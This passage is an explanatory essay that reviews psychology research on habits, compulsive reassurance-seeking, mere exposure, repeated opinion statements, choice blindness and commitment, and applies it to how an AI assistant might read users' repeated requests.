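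People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. Among people with weak habits, those given stale popcorn ate 30 percentage points less of the box than those given fresh popcorn. People with strong habits ate about 63% of the box, and the estimated difference between fresh and stale was about 10 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Another 60 people got the same popcorn while watching music videos in a campus meeting room. There, even people with strong cinema habits ate 23 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale.

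Something about the cinema must have kept regular popcorn eaters eating the stale popcorn, because they didn't eat it in the meeting room. The cinema results alone couldn't rule out that they care less about freshness and were eating what they wanted, but in that case they should have eaten it in both places. For the same reason, we learn less from ten requests made at the same desk on ten Friday evenings than from a few made in different circumstances.

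*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that regular popcorn eaters may put up with the taste because a film may feel incomplete without popcorn. They would then be pursuing a goal rather than responding automatically. The meeting room result can't rule this out, because that goal would also disappear in a meeting room.

A second experiment helps with this objection. Neal and colleagues gave 89 cinema-goers a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied, so some had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. As before, people with strong habits who used their usual hand ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who used the other hand ate 13 percentage points less of the stale popcorn, even though they were still at the cinema and presumably wanted the full experience. However, eating with the other hand is awkward, and someone might put up with that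 or with stale popcorn, but not both.

The evidence is moderately strong. The 13-point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers recruited the meeting-room group separately, through flyers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The uncertainty around the 10-point difference in the cinema is wide enough to include a drop of more than 20 points. The experiments support the claim that habit made people less sensitive to taste, but they don't show that taste had no effect on habitual eaters.

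### Wanting without liking

Someone who eats stale popcorn out of habit may feel no struggle. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) quote an old story about a man who told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that the man was smoking at that moment. He had lit up automatically after finishing the apple, and could presumably have stopped once he noticed.

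A compulsion is different because noticing it isn't enough to stop it. The person feels driven to act and often disapproves of the urge, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Robinson and Berridge explain addiction by separating "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. In some people, repeated drug use makes the brain systems that produce "wanting" react more strongly to reminders of the drug. This change can last for years without any increase in pleasure, so strong urges can return despite a sincere desire to quit.

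Wanting can even occur without awareness. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for a salt solution. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge also object to treating any behaviour that outlasts its reward as a habit, because wanting can produce the same behaviour. Their objection applies to the popcorn experiment too, since being in the cinema could have made people want popcorn they didn't like. Whether people ate from habit or from wanting, the amount they ate was a poor guide to what they liked.

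### Reassurance that doesn't last

Some compulsions bring relief instead of pleasure. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who fears they left the stove on may ask a relative to confirm that they didn't. The answer lowers their anxiety, which makes them more likely to ask the next time they have a doubt. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, the relief is temporary, and asking helps maintain the disorder because the person never finds out that nothing bad would have happened if they hadn't asked. Patients interviewed for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* described the behaviour as hard to resist, time-consuming and disruptive.

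Checking can also increase the doubt it is meant to settle. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes experiments by Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt, since replicated, in which repeated checking made people's memory of what they had checked less confident but no less accurate. So someone who asks the same question every night may do so partly because asking the night before increased their doubt.

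In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026), three Yale clinicians argue that chatbots could make this cycle worse. Relatives get tired of answering or refuse, but a chatbot is always available, and the user can rephrase a question until the answer feels certain enough. The argument is plausible but rests on the similarity between chatbots and accommodating relatives. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether AI reassurance interferes with the learning that OCD treatment depends on.

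### What studies of chatbot users have measured

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that looked for wanting without liking. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for five to ten minutes. The researchers adjusted the model so that some people got a warm version that tried to build a relationship and others got a cold, formal one. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Once a week they also rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which was the main measure of wanting.

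In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in all groups, and more steeply with the warm versions. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. If both trends went up or down at random, 25% of people would fit that description, so the randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. But feeling sad at the end of a conversation is very different from being unable to stop, and the increase came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers also set the schedule,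 so coming back every day wasn't a sign of an urge.

People who use chatbots more show more signs of compulsion, though we don't know which causes which. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent longer using it finished with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for starting scores. But participants chose how long to spend, so something else in their lives could have raised both. Starting scores were also low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence.

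Researchers can also study repeated use by interrupting it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Among those in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% complied fully, so most of them could stop for two weeks when paid to. The researchers recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

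Two weeks after the break ended, people in the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the others did. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, however, the groups did not differ significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious when users say they have cut down.

Many people stop on their own. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots. We don't know what happened to the people who didn't reply.

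### What users say about themselves

Users' accounts describe the experience better than the trials do, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, including symptoms and attempts to recover. These are anecdotes from people who chose to write about a problem. In interviews for *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, adults with OCD described how search engines, health portals and messaging apps let them check things and seek reassurance, but this evidence isn't specific to chatbots.

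Other users describe something closer to endorsement. In the ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who used chatbots every day often said that chatbots had given them more control over their lives, and that this was an important reason they kept using them. They could be right about why they use chatbots, or they could be mistaken, like the popcorn eaters who believed they ate for the taste.

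*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not establish a distinct behavioural addiction. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume a user is addicted just because they return every night, though some people may still use these systems compulsively, particularly those who already have a condition such as OCD.

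### Three people with the same nightly question

Suppose Dan, Ruth and Omar each ask an assistant at eleven every night whether the report they sent that day had any serious mistakes.

Dan began asking during a busy month, and now closing his work files brings the question to mind. Ruth asks because she is terrified that she has ruined something. The answer calms her for a few minutes, then she wonders whether she pasted in the right version. After Omar sent a client the wrong figures, he decided to have every report checked once before bed, and he still thinks this is a good rule. As with Frankfurt's three addicts, someone who knew only when they acted couldn't tell them apart.

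The research above suggests how they might behave when something changes, although nobody has tested these predictions on users of assistants.

| What changes | Dan (habit) | Ruth (compulsion) | Omar (endorsed policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He or she sent no report today | May open the assistant anyway | May ask about an older report | Doesn't ask |
| He or she spends a week in a hotel | Often forgets | Asks whenever the doubt returns | Asks, or decides to skip the check |
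| The assistant is unavailable | Goes to bed | Rereads the report repeatedly or wakes her husband | Checks it once himself |

Dependence on a time or place is a weak sign of habit by itself. Omar asks at eleven because he chose that time. Compulsive urges can depend on the setting too. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke, who typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon have one. By contrast, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) describes young adults who depended on chatbots and used them in many contexts, whether or not it was appropriate. So if a request continues in a new place, simple habit becomes less likely, but compulsion may not.

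Even so, a long record can be more useful if the setting changes partway through. Neal and colleagues cite research in which people stopped acting on their habits after moving to a new home that lacked the old cues. If the weekend worker moved house halfway through the ten requests and kept asking, habit would be less likely to explain all ten, so they would be better evidence of endorsement.

Stated regret is more direct. If Ruth says, "I hate that I need to ask you this," she is rejecting the motive as well as complaining about the lost sleep. But we can learn little from an absence of regret. Dan may feel no regret because he has never thought about what he is doing, and Zaboski and colleagues note that patients may hide their AI use out of shame or not realise it is a problem.

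Repeated failed attempts to stop are good evidence of compulsion, especially if the person wanted to stop for their own reasons and not just because someone else complained. We can't use this evidence to distinguish Dan from Omar, since neither has tried to stop. If Dan did try, he might succeed just by changing his evening routine.

The most useful test for telling Dan and Omar apart is a night with no report, which removes the usual reason for asking, just as stale popcorn removes the usual reason for eating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three explanations start out equally likely, and that the chance of asking anyway is 0.6 for habit, 0.5 for compulsion and 0.05 for an endorsed policy. If the user asks, the probability of an endorsed policy falls from 0.33 to about 0.04. If the user doesn't ask, it rises to only about 0.51, because people with habits and compulsions also skip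 some nights.

An assistant could distinguish Ruth from Omar by looking at how each conversation ends. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the person knew when to stop. Someone using a chatbot as a practical aid stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when they feel a certain way. Omar reads the answer, corrects any mistake and closes the laptop, whereas Ruth gets the same answer and asks again in different words. The clinicians proposed this as one way to recognise compulsive use and have not yet shown that it works reliably, but an assistant might notice the pattern within a single session.

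### Habits that people approve of

One objection is that people often approve of their habits, and many adopt them on purpose. *Pro-environmental habits* gives the example of someone who decides to floss and eventually does it automatically after brushing their teeth. Omar's rule could become automatic too. After a year, he might ask his nightly question without thinking about the client or the wrong figures, and still endorse the rule just as much. A habit may even be the best way to carry out a policy like his, because he no longer has to remember it when he is tired.

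The objection is correct, so an assistant shouldn't treat evidence of habit as evidence against endorsement. But once Omar's question is automatic, it may come up every night whether or not he still approves of the rule, so we would need other evidence, such as his original decision, to tell whether he does.

That decision is evidence, but it can go out of date. Neal and colleagues say that habits usually begin with people pursuing a goal and later depend much less on it. Suppose Omar's company starts having a colleague check every report before it goes out. If he keeps asking at eleven, he may have decided that a second check is worthwhile, or he may be asking out of habit after his original reason has gone, and we can't tell which from a decision he made a year ago.

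People may not form a view about a habit until something interrupts it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users of AI language models in South Korea were asked to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Several realised that they had been handing over tasks they considered central to their profession. But one graduate student concluded that she was a researcher and not a developer, and that learning to code without AI wasn't worth her time. She planned to keep relying on AI for coding, as she had before the study, but now she had a reason.

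## Opinions that grow stronger by being repeated

The graduate student who worked without AI for four days came back with a reason for relying on it. But an opinion can also grow stronger without any new reason, because it keeps coming up. Each time the weekend worker asks for a Saturday plan, they encounter the idea of weekend work again and often state a view of it. Psychologists have studied the effects of both encountering an idea repeatedly and stating an opinion repeatedly.

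### Liking what is familiar

Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeatedly encountering a thing is enough to make people like it more. Exposure is "mere" when people only have to perceive the thing.

Zajonc's 1968 monograph "Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure" first compares how much people like things with how often their names appear in print. When students ranked ten countries by how much they liked them, the order closely matched how often the countries' names appeared (a rank correlation of 0.89). The correlation was also 0.89 for flowers, and 0.85 for vegetables. But these correlations don't show that exposure causes liking, since people may write more about things they already like.

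So Zajonc also ran experiments with things that people had no opinion about. In one, students pronounced nonsense words, some of them once and others up to 25 times. They then heard that the words were Turkish adjectives and guessed whether each meant something good or bad. The more often they had pronounced a word, the more positive they thought its meaning was. Zajonc found the same pattern with characters that looked Chinese and with photographs of men's faces. However, *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a study of faces that found no such effect, possibly because people are reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on their face.

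More exposure eventually stops helping. A meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises and then falls, roughly as

liking = a + bn − cn²,

where n is the number of exposures. This curve peaks at n = b/(2c). If b were 0.2 and c were 0.005, for example, liking would rise until the twentieth exposure and fall after that. There is no single turning point for everything, because the shape of the curve depends on what people are exposed to and for how long. The meta-analysis found the rise and fall for things people saw but not for things they heard.

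Exposure can also deepen a dislike. *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992) cites experiments from the early 1970s in which people came to think worse of things they had disliked at the start, or that the researchers had repeatedly paired with something bad. Downing et al. suspect that people in such experiments silently repeat their judgment each time they see the thing. A worker with no strong feelings about Saturdays might therefore warm to the idea over ten sessions, while one who dreads them might dread them more.

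Mere exposure probably influences the weekend worker only slightly, because the worker knows far more about weekends than students knew about nonsense words. Stating an opinion repeatedly is closer to what the worker does.

### Faster answers and more extreme ones

*Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression* (Powell and Fazio, 1984) measured accessibility, or how easily an attitude comes to mind. People stated their attitudes on various issues zero, one, three or six times, then were timed answering a further question about each issue. They answered faster about issues they had already given a view on, and the first few statements made the most difference.

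Powell and Fazio did not find that repetition made attitudes more extreme. Downing and colleagues suspected that the rating scales had hidden the effect, so they repeated the experiment with two kinds of question. Their 150 students gave views on 15 issues, such as abortion rights, acid rain and aid to Poland. Each student stated a view on some issues once, on others two, four or six times, and on the rest not at all.

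In the first questionnaire, half of the students marked their views on nine-point scales, for instance from "bad" to "good". The other half chose one of the two words. Everyone then rated most of the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support" and, after that, answered timed yes-or-no questions on a computer.

Repetition made answers faster whichever questionnaire the students had filled in. In the first round of timed questions, both groups answered about 0.13 seconds faster on issues they had given a view on six times than on new issues. The difference was gone by the second round.

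With repetition, only the students who had made two-way choices moved their ratings further from the middle of the 29-point scale. Downing and colleagues think the other students remembered roughly where they had marked the nine-point scales and stayed near that position. A student who had circled 7 out of 9 several times would look for a similar place on the longer scale, while one who had only circled "good" had no position to remember. The researchers had no direct evidence of these memories, and the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

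Another possible explanation is that two-way choices forced students with no opinion to pick a side, which they then stuck to. To test this, Downing and colleagues asked 61 other students to say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and told them it was fine not to feel much either way. Each issue came up once, three times or five times. The students' later ratings averaged 7.8 points from the middle of the scale for issues they had spoken about once and 9.1 points for issues they had spoken about five times, out of a possible 14.

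The students' statements also seemed to become slightly more extreme and less detailed as they repeated them, though both trends were weak enough that they could be due to chance. If the same thing happened to the weekend worker, "I'd like to finish the reports, although I do miss Sunday lunch" might become "I work weekends".

### Stronger opinions or bolder ratings?

Even facts can seem more extreme after repetition. In their third study, Downing and colleagues showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades from pure red through purple to pure blue. Each character appeared three, five or eight times, and the students described its colour each time. Later they saw the characters in black and rated the colours they remembered on a nine-point scale. They remembered the characters they had seen more often as closer to pure red or pure blue.

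Downing and colleagues suggest that people associate a thing more strongly with the label they keep giving it. Someone who has called a purplish character "red" eight times remembers the label better than the actual color. They are careful not to claim that attitudes become more extreme in exactly the same way.

In the doctoral thesis *Real or Artifact*, Norris (2011) tested whether the judgments really change or people just use the scale differently. Someone who has called a character red many times may feel surer that it was red, and choose the end of the scale to express that confidence. Norris repeated the colour task with 293 people. Half recalled the colours on a numbered scale, and the other half on a scale of actual shades.

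Repetition made both groups more confident. It also moved answers on the numbered scale further from the middle, from an average of 2.53 points away after three viewings to 2.65 after eight, but there was no such increase on the scale of actual shades. So at least part of the effect seems to come from how people read a numbered scale. But both groups remembered the colours as more extreme than they were, by about 0.3 points on average, which suggests that their memories had changed too. Nobody saw a character only once, so we can't tell whether that exaggeration needed any repetition.

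An assistant that reads a user's messages faces a similar problem. If the weekend worker writes "I'd quite like to work Saturday" in April and "I definitely want to work Saturday" in June, the worker may want it more, or may want it just as much but be more certain of it.

If attitudes do change, one reason may be that people count their own past verdicts as evidence. Norris illustrates this with a model by Judd and Brauer, in which a person's evaluation adds up what they know about a thing, weighting each point by how certain they are of it. In her example, someone considers Timex watches for the first time. They are 80% sure the watches are cheap and 60% sure they are trendy, which are both good, and 30% sure that the battery life is short, which is bad:

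0.8 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1.

The next time, the person also remembers having liked the watches, which adds 0.16 and brings the total to 1.26. As they keep repeating the verdict, they give more weight to it and to the good points that agree with it, and they forget about the battery. The total eventually reaches 2.65. These numbers only illustrate the model, but they show how a preference could become harder to change without any new reason in its favour.

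### When other people repeat your arguments

People who already agree on an issue tend to become more extreme when they discuss it together. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) asked how much of this comes from hearing other people and how much from stating one's own view. People do both in an ordinary discussion, so the researchers set up discussions in which the two could vary separately.

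Researchers put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues. Within each group, the students met in pairs 15 times and took turns speaking for 30 seconds about an assigned issue. Each student stated a view on some issues up to six times and on others not at all. The researchers separately varied how often each student heard about each issue.

Each additional time a student stated their own view, their final rating moved about 0.09 points further from the middle of a 29-point scale, so six statements would move it about half a point. Hearing a view more often had no reliable effect. There may have been an effect of about 0.21 points for each additional person a student heard it from, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

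Stating a view strengthened it more in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Brauer and colleagues tested this in more natural 16-minute discussions among groups of three. They secretly told one member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid reusing them. Each statement strengthened opinions by about 0.44 points when that member reused arguments, compared with 0.14 when they avoided it. The difference was only marginally significant with every group included, and became significant when the researchers excluded one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues.

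Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument. An assistant does much the same thing when it opens its reply with "Since finishing the reports will make Monday easier", which repeats the worker's own argument. In the experiments, though, it was other students who used the arguments, and people may care less about a machine's approval.

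### Lying about an opinion can make it last

In *The Effects of Dissimulation on the Accessibility and Predictive Power of Weakly Held Attitudes*, Johar and Sengupta (2002) found that repeatedly saying something you don't believe can strengthen what you do believe. In their experiment, 77 students said whether they liked various brands, answering truthfully ten times about some and falsely ten times about others. They then gave their true views of all the brands as quickly as they could. For brands that tended to evoke weak attitudes, they took 1.22 seconds if they had not previously answered, 0.95 if they had told the truth and 1.03 if they had lied.

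This is probably because people have to think of their true attitude to state the opposite, so they rehearse it even when they lie about it.

A second experiment tested whether these attitudes also last longer. Students read about four unfamiliar Canadian chocolate bars. Some then gave their true opinion of each bar five times, some gave the opposite opinion five times, and a control group unscrambled the bars' names. Two days later, 84 students rated the bars again. The average correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.87 for those who had told the truth, 0.84 for those who had lied and 0.51 for the control group.

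This study is the most direct evidence here that repetition can produce stability. The students knew equally little about the bars, and the researchers grouped them at random, so the truthful group had no better reasons for its opinions than the control group did. Yet an observer who saw only the ratings might have thought the truthful group's preferences were better considered. The exact figures are uncertain, because each student rated only four bars and fewer than half of the original 178 students took part in the second session.

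The results for the students who lied raise another problem for an assistant. Suppose the weekend worker hates working weekends but always sounds keen, in case the employer reads the conversations. After ten sessions the assistant would have a consistent record of enthusiasm, while the worker's dislike might have grown firmer. Whether the dislike grows firmer depends on how the worker came to lie. Johar and Sengupta told their students to lie, and note that people who freely choose to lie, and feel responsible for harm that results, may instead start to believe what they said.

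### From one session to several months

In some ways, the students who spoke aloud resemble people using a chatbot. They used their own words, could be as neutral as they liked, and still gave more extreme ratings after repeating themselves. Remembering a mark on a nine-point scale seems to have kept other students' ratings steady, but an ordinary conversation with an assistant has no such mark to remember.

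But a request isn't always a statement of opinion. Someone who asks how to fit three reports into Saturday hasn't said they like working on Saturdays. The request might still bring their attitude to mind, and that could be enough to strengthen it. Norris describes research from 1991 in which people who repeatedly gave their view on one issue, such as a ban on nuclear testing, also became more extreme on a related issue they hadn't been asked about.

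Timing is a bigger difference. The students repeated themselves within minutes, whereas the weekend worker does so about once a week. Most of these experiments ended the same day, and even the chocolate experiment lasted only two days. Downing and colleagues suspected that the effects fade.

How much ten weekly statements add up to depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each statement makes an attitude more extreme by an amount s, and a fraction d of the accumulated effect survives until the following week. After n weekly statements, the total is

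s(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d).

In the more natural discussions that Brauer and colleagues studied, s averaged 0.29 points. If half of the effect survived each week, ten weekly statements would make the attitude about 0.6 points more extreme, out of a possible 14. If 90% survived, the increase would be about 1.9 points. No experiment described here measured d, the fraction that survives, over weeks, so the effect of repetition could be small or fairly large.

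Events between sessions, such as a miserable Saturday at the office or a wonderful one at the beach, could also matter more than what a worker typed the day before.

### Finding out what you think

Someone could reply that repetition is useful because people often discover what they think by saying it. The first time the worker mentions weekends, they may not know how they feel about the subject. After several conversations, they may have realised that they like quiet Saturdays and resent missing Sunday lunch. Their later statements would then be firmer because they understand their own views better.

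This surely happens sometimes. Petrocelli and colleagues found that people who express an attitude repeatedly feel clearer about what it is. The experiment with the chocolate bars also offers some support, because the students who lied kept their true opinions rather than adopting the ones they had stated. But they had formed those opinions only minutes before the repetition began, so the experiment shows that repetition can preserve a new opinion, not that it can uncover one someone already had.

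The colour experiments are a better test because the colours had a right answer. If repetition only helped people find that answer, their judgments should have become more accurate. In Norris's experiment, people who used the actual shades were more confident after eight viewings than after three, but they exaggerated the colours about as much. Someone who exaggerated a preference would have more trouble noticing, because there is nothing like a colour chart to check it against.

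Changes in how a person states an opinion may help to show whether they are discovering it or rehearsing it. A worker who is discovering what they think will probably add details, such as which weekends they mind working and why, while one who is only rehearsing an opinion may repeat it in fewer words and leave out the doubts. This is a weak test, because people also shorten what they say when they are bored or assume the listener remembers. Some of the students who spoke aloud began their answers with words like "As I already said".

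Even when people discover what they really want, they may not endorse it. After asking for a sixth Saturday plan, the worker may realise that they do want to work weekends but wish they didn't.

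## Choice blindness and the pull of one's earlier answers

Someone who repeats an opinion usually remembers holding it. But researchers at Lund University in Sweden have asked people to explain answers that were presented as their own but that they never gave. Many people don't object, and defend the answers as if they were theirs. The researchers call this choice blindness. An assistant that draws on earlier sessions may also tell users they said something they didn't.

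### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

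People noticed only 13% of the swaps straight away. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. People were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked less alike.

Independent raters judged the explanations for swapped faces to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people praised features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been why they made their original choice. So the weekend worker's fluent reason for working on Saturdays may not be why they started.

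### Moral and political opinions

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested opinions that people probably care about more than which of two strangers is more attractive. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page, they saw reversed versions of two statements, because a slip of paper carrying the originals had stuck to the back of the clipboard. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

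Participants read these answers aloud and explained them. They corrected 44% of the reversals for statements of general principle and 50% for statements about current issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme views noticed more often, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was 1 or 9.

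In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed 140 people in one experiment and 232 in another for a week. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals on a 100-point scale. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these, chosen at random, to the other side of the scale. Half only read out and confirmed their answers, while the other half also explained them. Everyone could press a button to change an answer, but they accepted about half of the altered ones.

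Participants rated the proposals again a few minutes later. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 73% in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side from the original. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the software had not changed.

These percentages probably exaggerate the effect. People were more likely to accept changes to answers they were less sure of, and those answers tended to be closer to the middle, where a small shift is enough to change sides. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, including the ones people corrected. On that basis, the alterations moved opinions by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 points after a week.

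Across all altered answers, having to explain an answer made no reliable difference to how far it moved. Among the altered answers that people accepted, those they had explained moved about 10 points further than those they had only confirmed, and most of this difference remained a week later. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of them, so the answers they accepted may have been less strongly held to begin with.

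Other studies of lasting effects have conflicting results. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that swapping faces changed people's preferences immediately, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the change was gone after a week. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's political answers shortly before a Swedish election and shifted some people's voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no such shift in Argentina.

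### Noticing without objecting

Most of these studies count a swap as unnoticed if the person doesn't mention it, but people can notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which photographs they had swapped, participants correctly identified about five in six of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at those swaps, as at the ones they reported. Nine of the ten people who never mentioned a swap at the time said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

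In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces and later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. So people probably do miss some swaps, but the original studies likely overestimated how many.

Trust also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. A user who thinks an assistant's records are accurate might similarly doubt their own memory before doubting the records.

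Keeping quiet doesn't necessarily protect someone's opinion. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which people who argued for a position in a role-play moved towards it. A worker who politely goes along with a mistaken reminder, and then explains why Saturdays matter, might be persuaded by their own explanation.

### From a small sign to a billboard

An earlier answer can influence people even when they remember it correctly. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what became known as the foot-in-the-door technique. In one, a researcher went door to door in California making a small request. Two weeks later, someone else asked the same residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard on their front lawn. Of those first asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the billboard, compared with 17%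 of people who had not been visited before. Even when the first request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed.

Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the first request changed how people saw themselves. In his 1984 book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini emphasised the wish to be consistent. Other people tend to see inconsistency as a fault, and sticking to an earlier decision saves the effort of rethinking it. If the weekend worker sticks to Saturdays to save that effort, their consistency is a sign that they haven't reconsidered.

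Cialdini argues that a commitment binds people most when it is active, public and effortful, and when they feel they made it freely. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, students estimated the lengths of lines and then heard other people give wrong answers. Students who had written down their estimates were less likely to go along with the wrong answers than students who had only made estimates in their heads. In a 1996 study by Delia Cioffi and Randy Garner, students volunteered for an education project either by filling in a form or by leaving one blank. About 49% of those who filled in the form turned up, compared with 17% of those who left it blank.

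A message to an assistant is active, written and usually voluntary, but it takes little effort and other people may never see it. By Cialdini's criteria, the worker should feel less committed to what they wrote than if they had told their colleagues the same thing.

Some people also care more about consistency than others. In 1995, Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire that measures this preference. Only people with high scores were more likely to agree to a large request after a small one. Ten matching requests are therefore weaker evidence of a settled view when they come from someone who hates to contradict themselves.

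The foot-in-the-door effect is usually much smaller than the billboard experiment suggests. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect.

### Do choices change preferences or reveal them?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. They rated the chosen products higher the second time and the rejected ones lower. Many psychologists concluded that choosing something makes people like it more, because they are uncomfortable doubting a decision they have already made.

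Chen and Risen object in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings could move apart like this even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice reveals more about what someone liked all along.

Suppose 60 people rate two posters, A and B. Thirty like A two points more than B, thirty like B two points more than A, and nobody changes their mind. But whenever someone rates the posters, an error shifts the gap between their ratings by two points towards A, two points towards B, or not at all, with equal probability. On average, ten people who prefer A and ten who prefer B will rate the posters equally.

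A researcher asks those 20 people to choose a poster, and each takes the one they really prefer. When they rate the posters again, the errors in the new ratings cancel out, so the chosen poster averages two points higher. The gap has grown from zero to two points, and it looks as if choosing changed their preferences.

Chen and Risen tested their argument by asking some people to rate a set of items twice before choosing. In the second rating, the items people later chose still rose relative to the ones they later rejected, and the choice can't have caused this change because it hadn't happened yet.

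In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that Chen and Risen's general proof contains a mistake, although a version of the result holds in a particular case. They also point out that ratings move apart in "blind choice" experiments, where people choose without seeing the options, so their choices can't reveal what they already preferred.

Choice blindness offers another way to answer the objection, because the experimenter decides which option people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then asked them to choose from the same pairs again. People chose the same face as before in 93% of the normal pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. These figures include the swaps that people noticed, so the difference doesn't come from excluding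 them. When people later rated the faces one at a time, they rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face in normal pairs but only 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs.

This is good evidence that believing you chose something can change what you prefer, at least for the rest of a session. But people had also just explained what they liked about the swapped face, and giving that explanation may have caused part of the change.

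If the same thing happens with weekend plans, the worker's first Saturday could be partly responsible for the second.

### "You told me you value your work"

An assistant with memory features can easily bring up what a user said months ago. Suppose the weekend worker hesitates over a Saturday plan, and the assistant replies, "You told me you value getting ahead at weekends." The likely effect depends on whether the reminder is accurate, wrong or selective.

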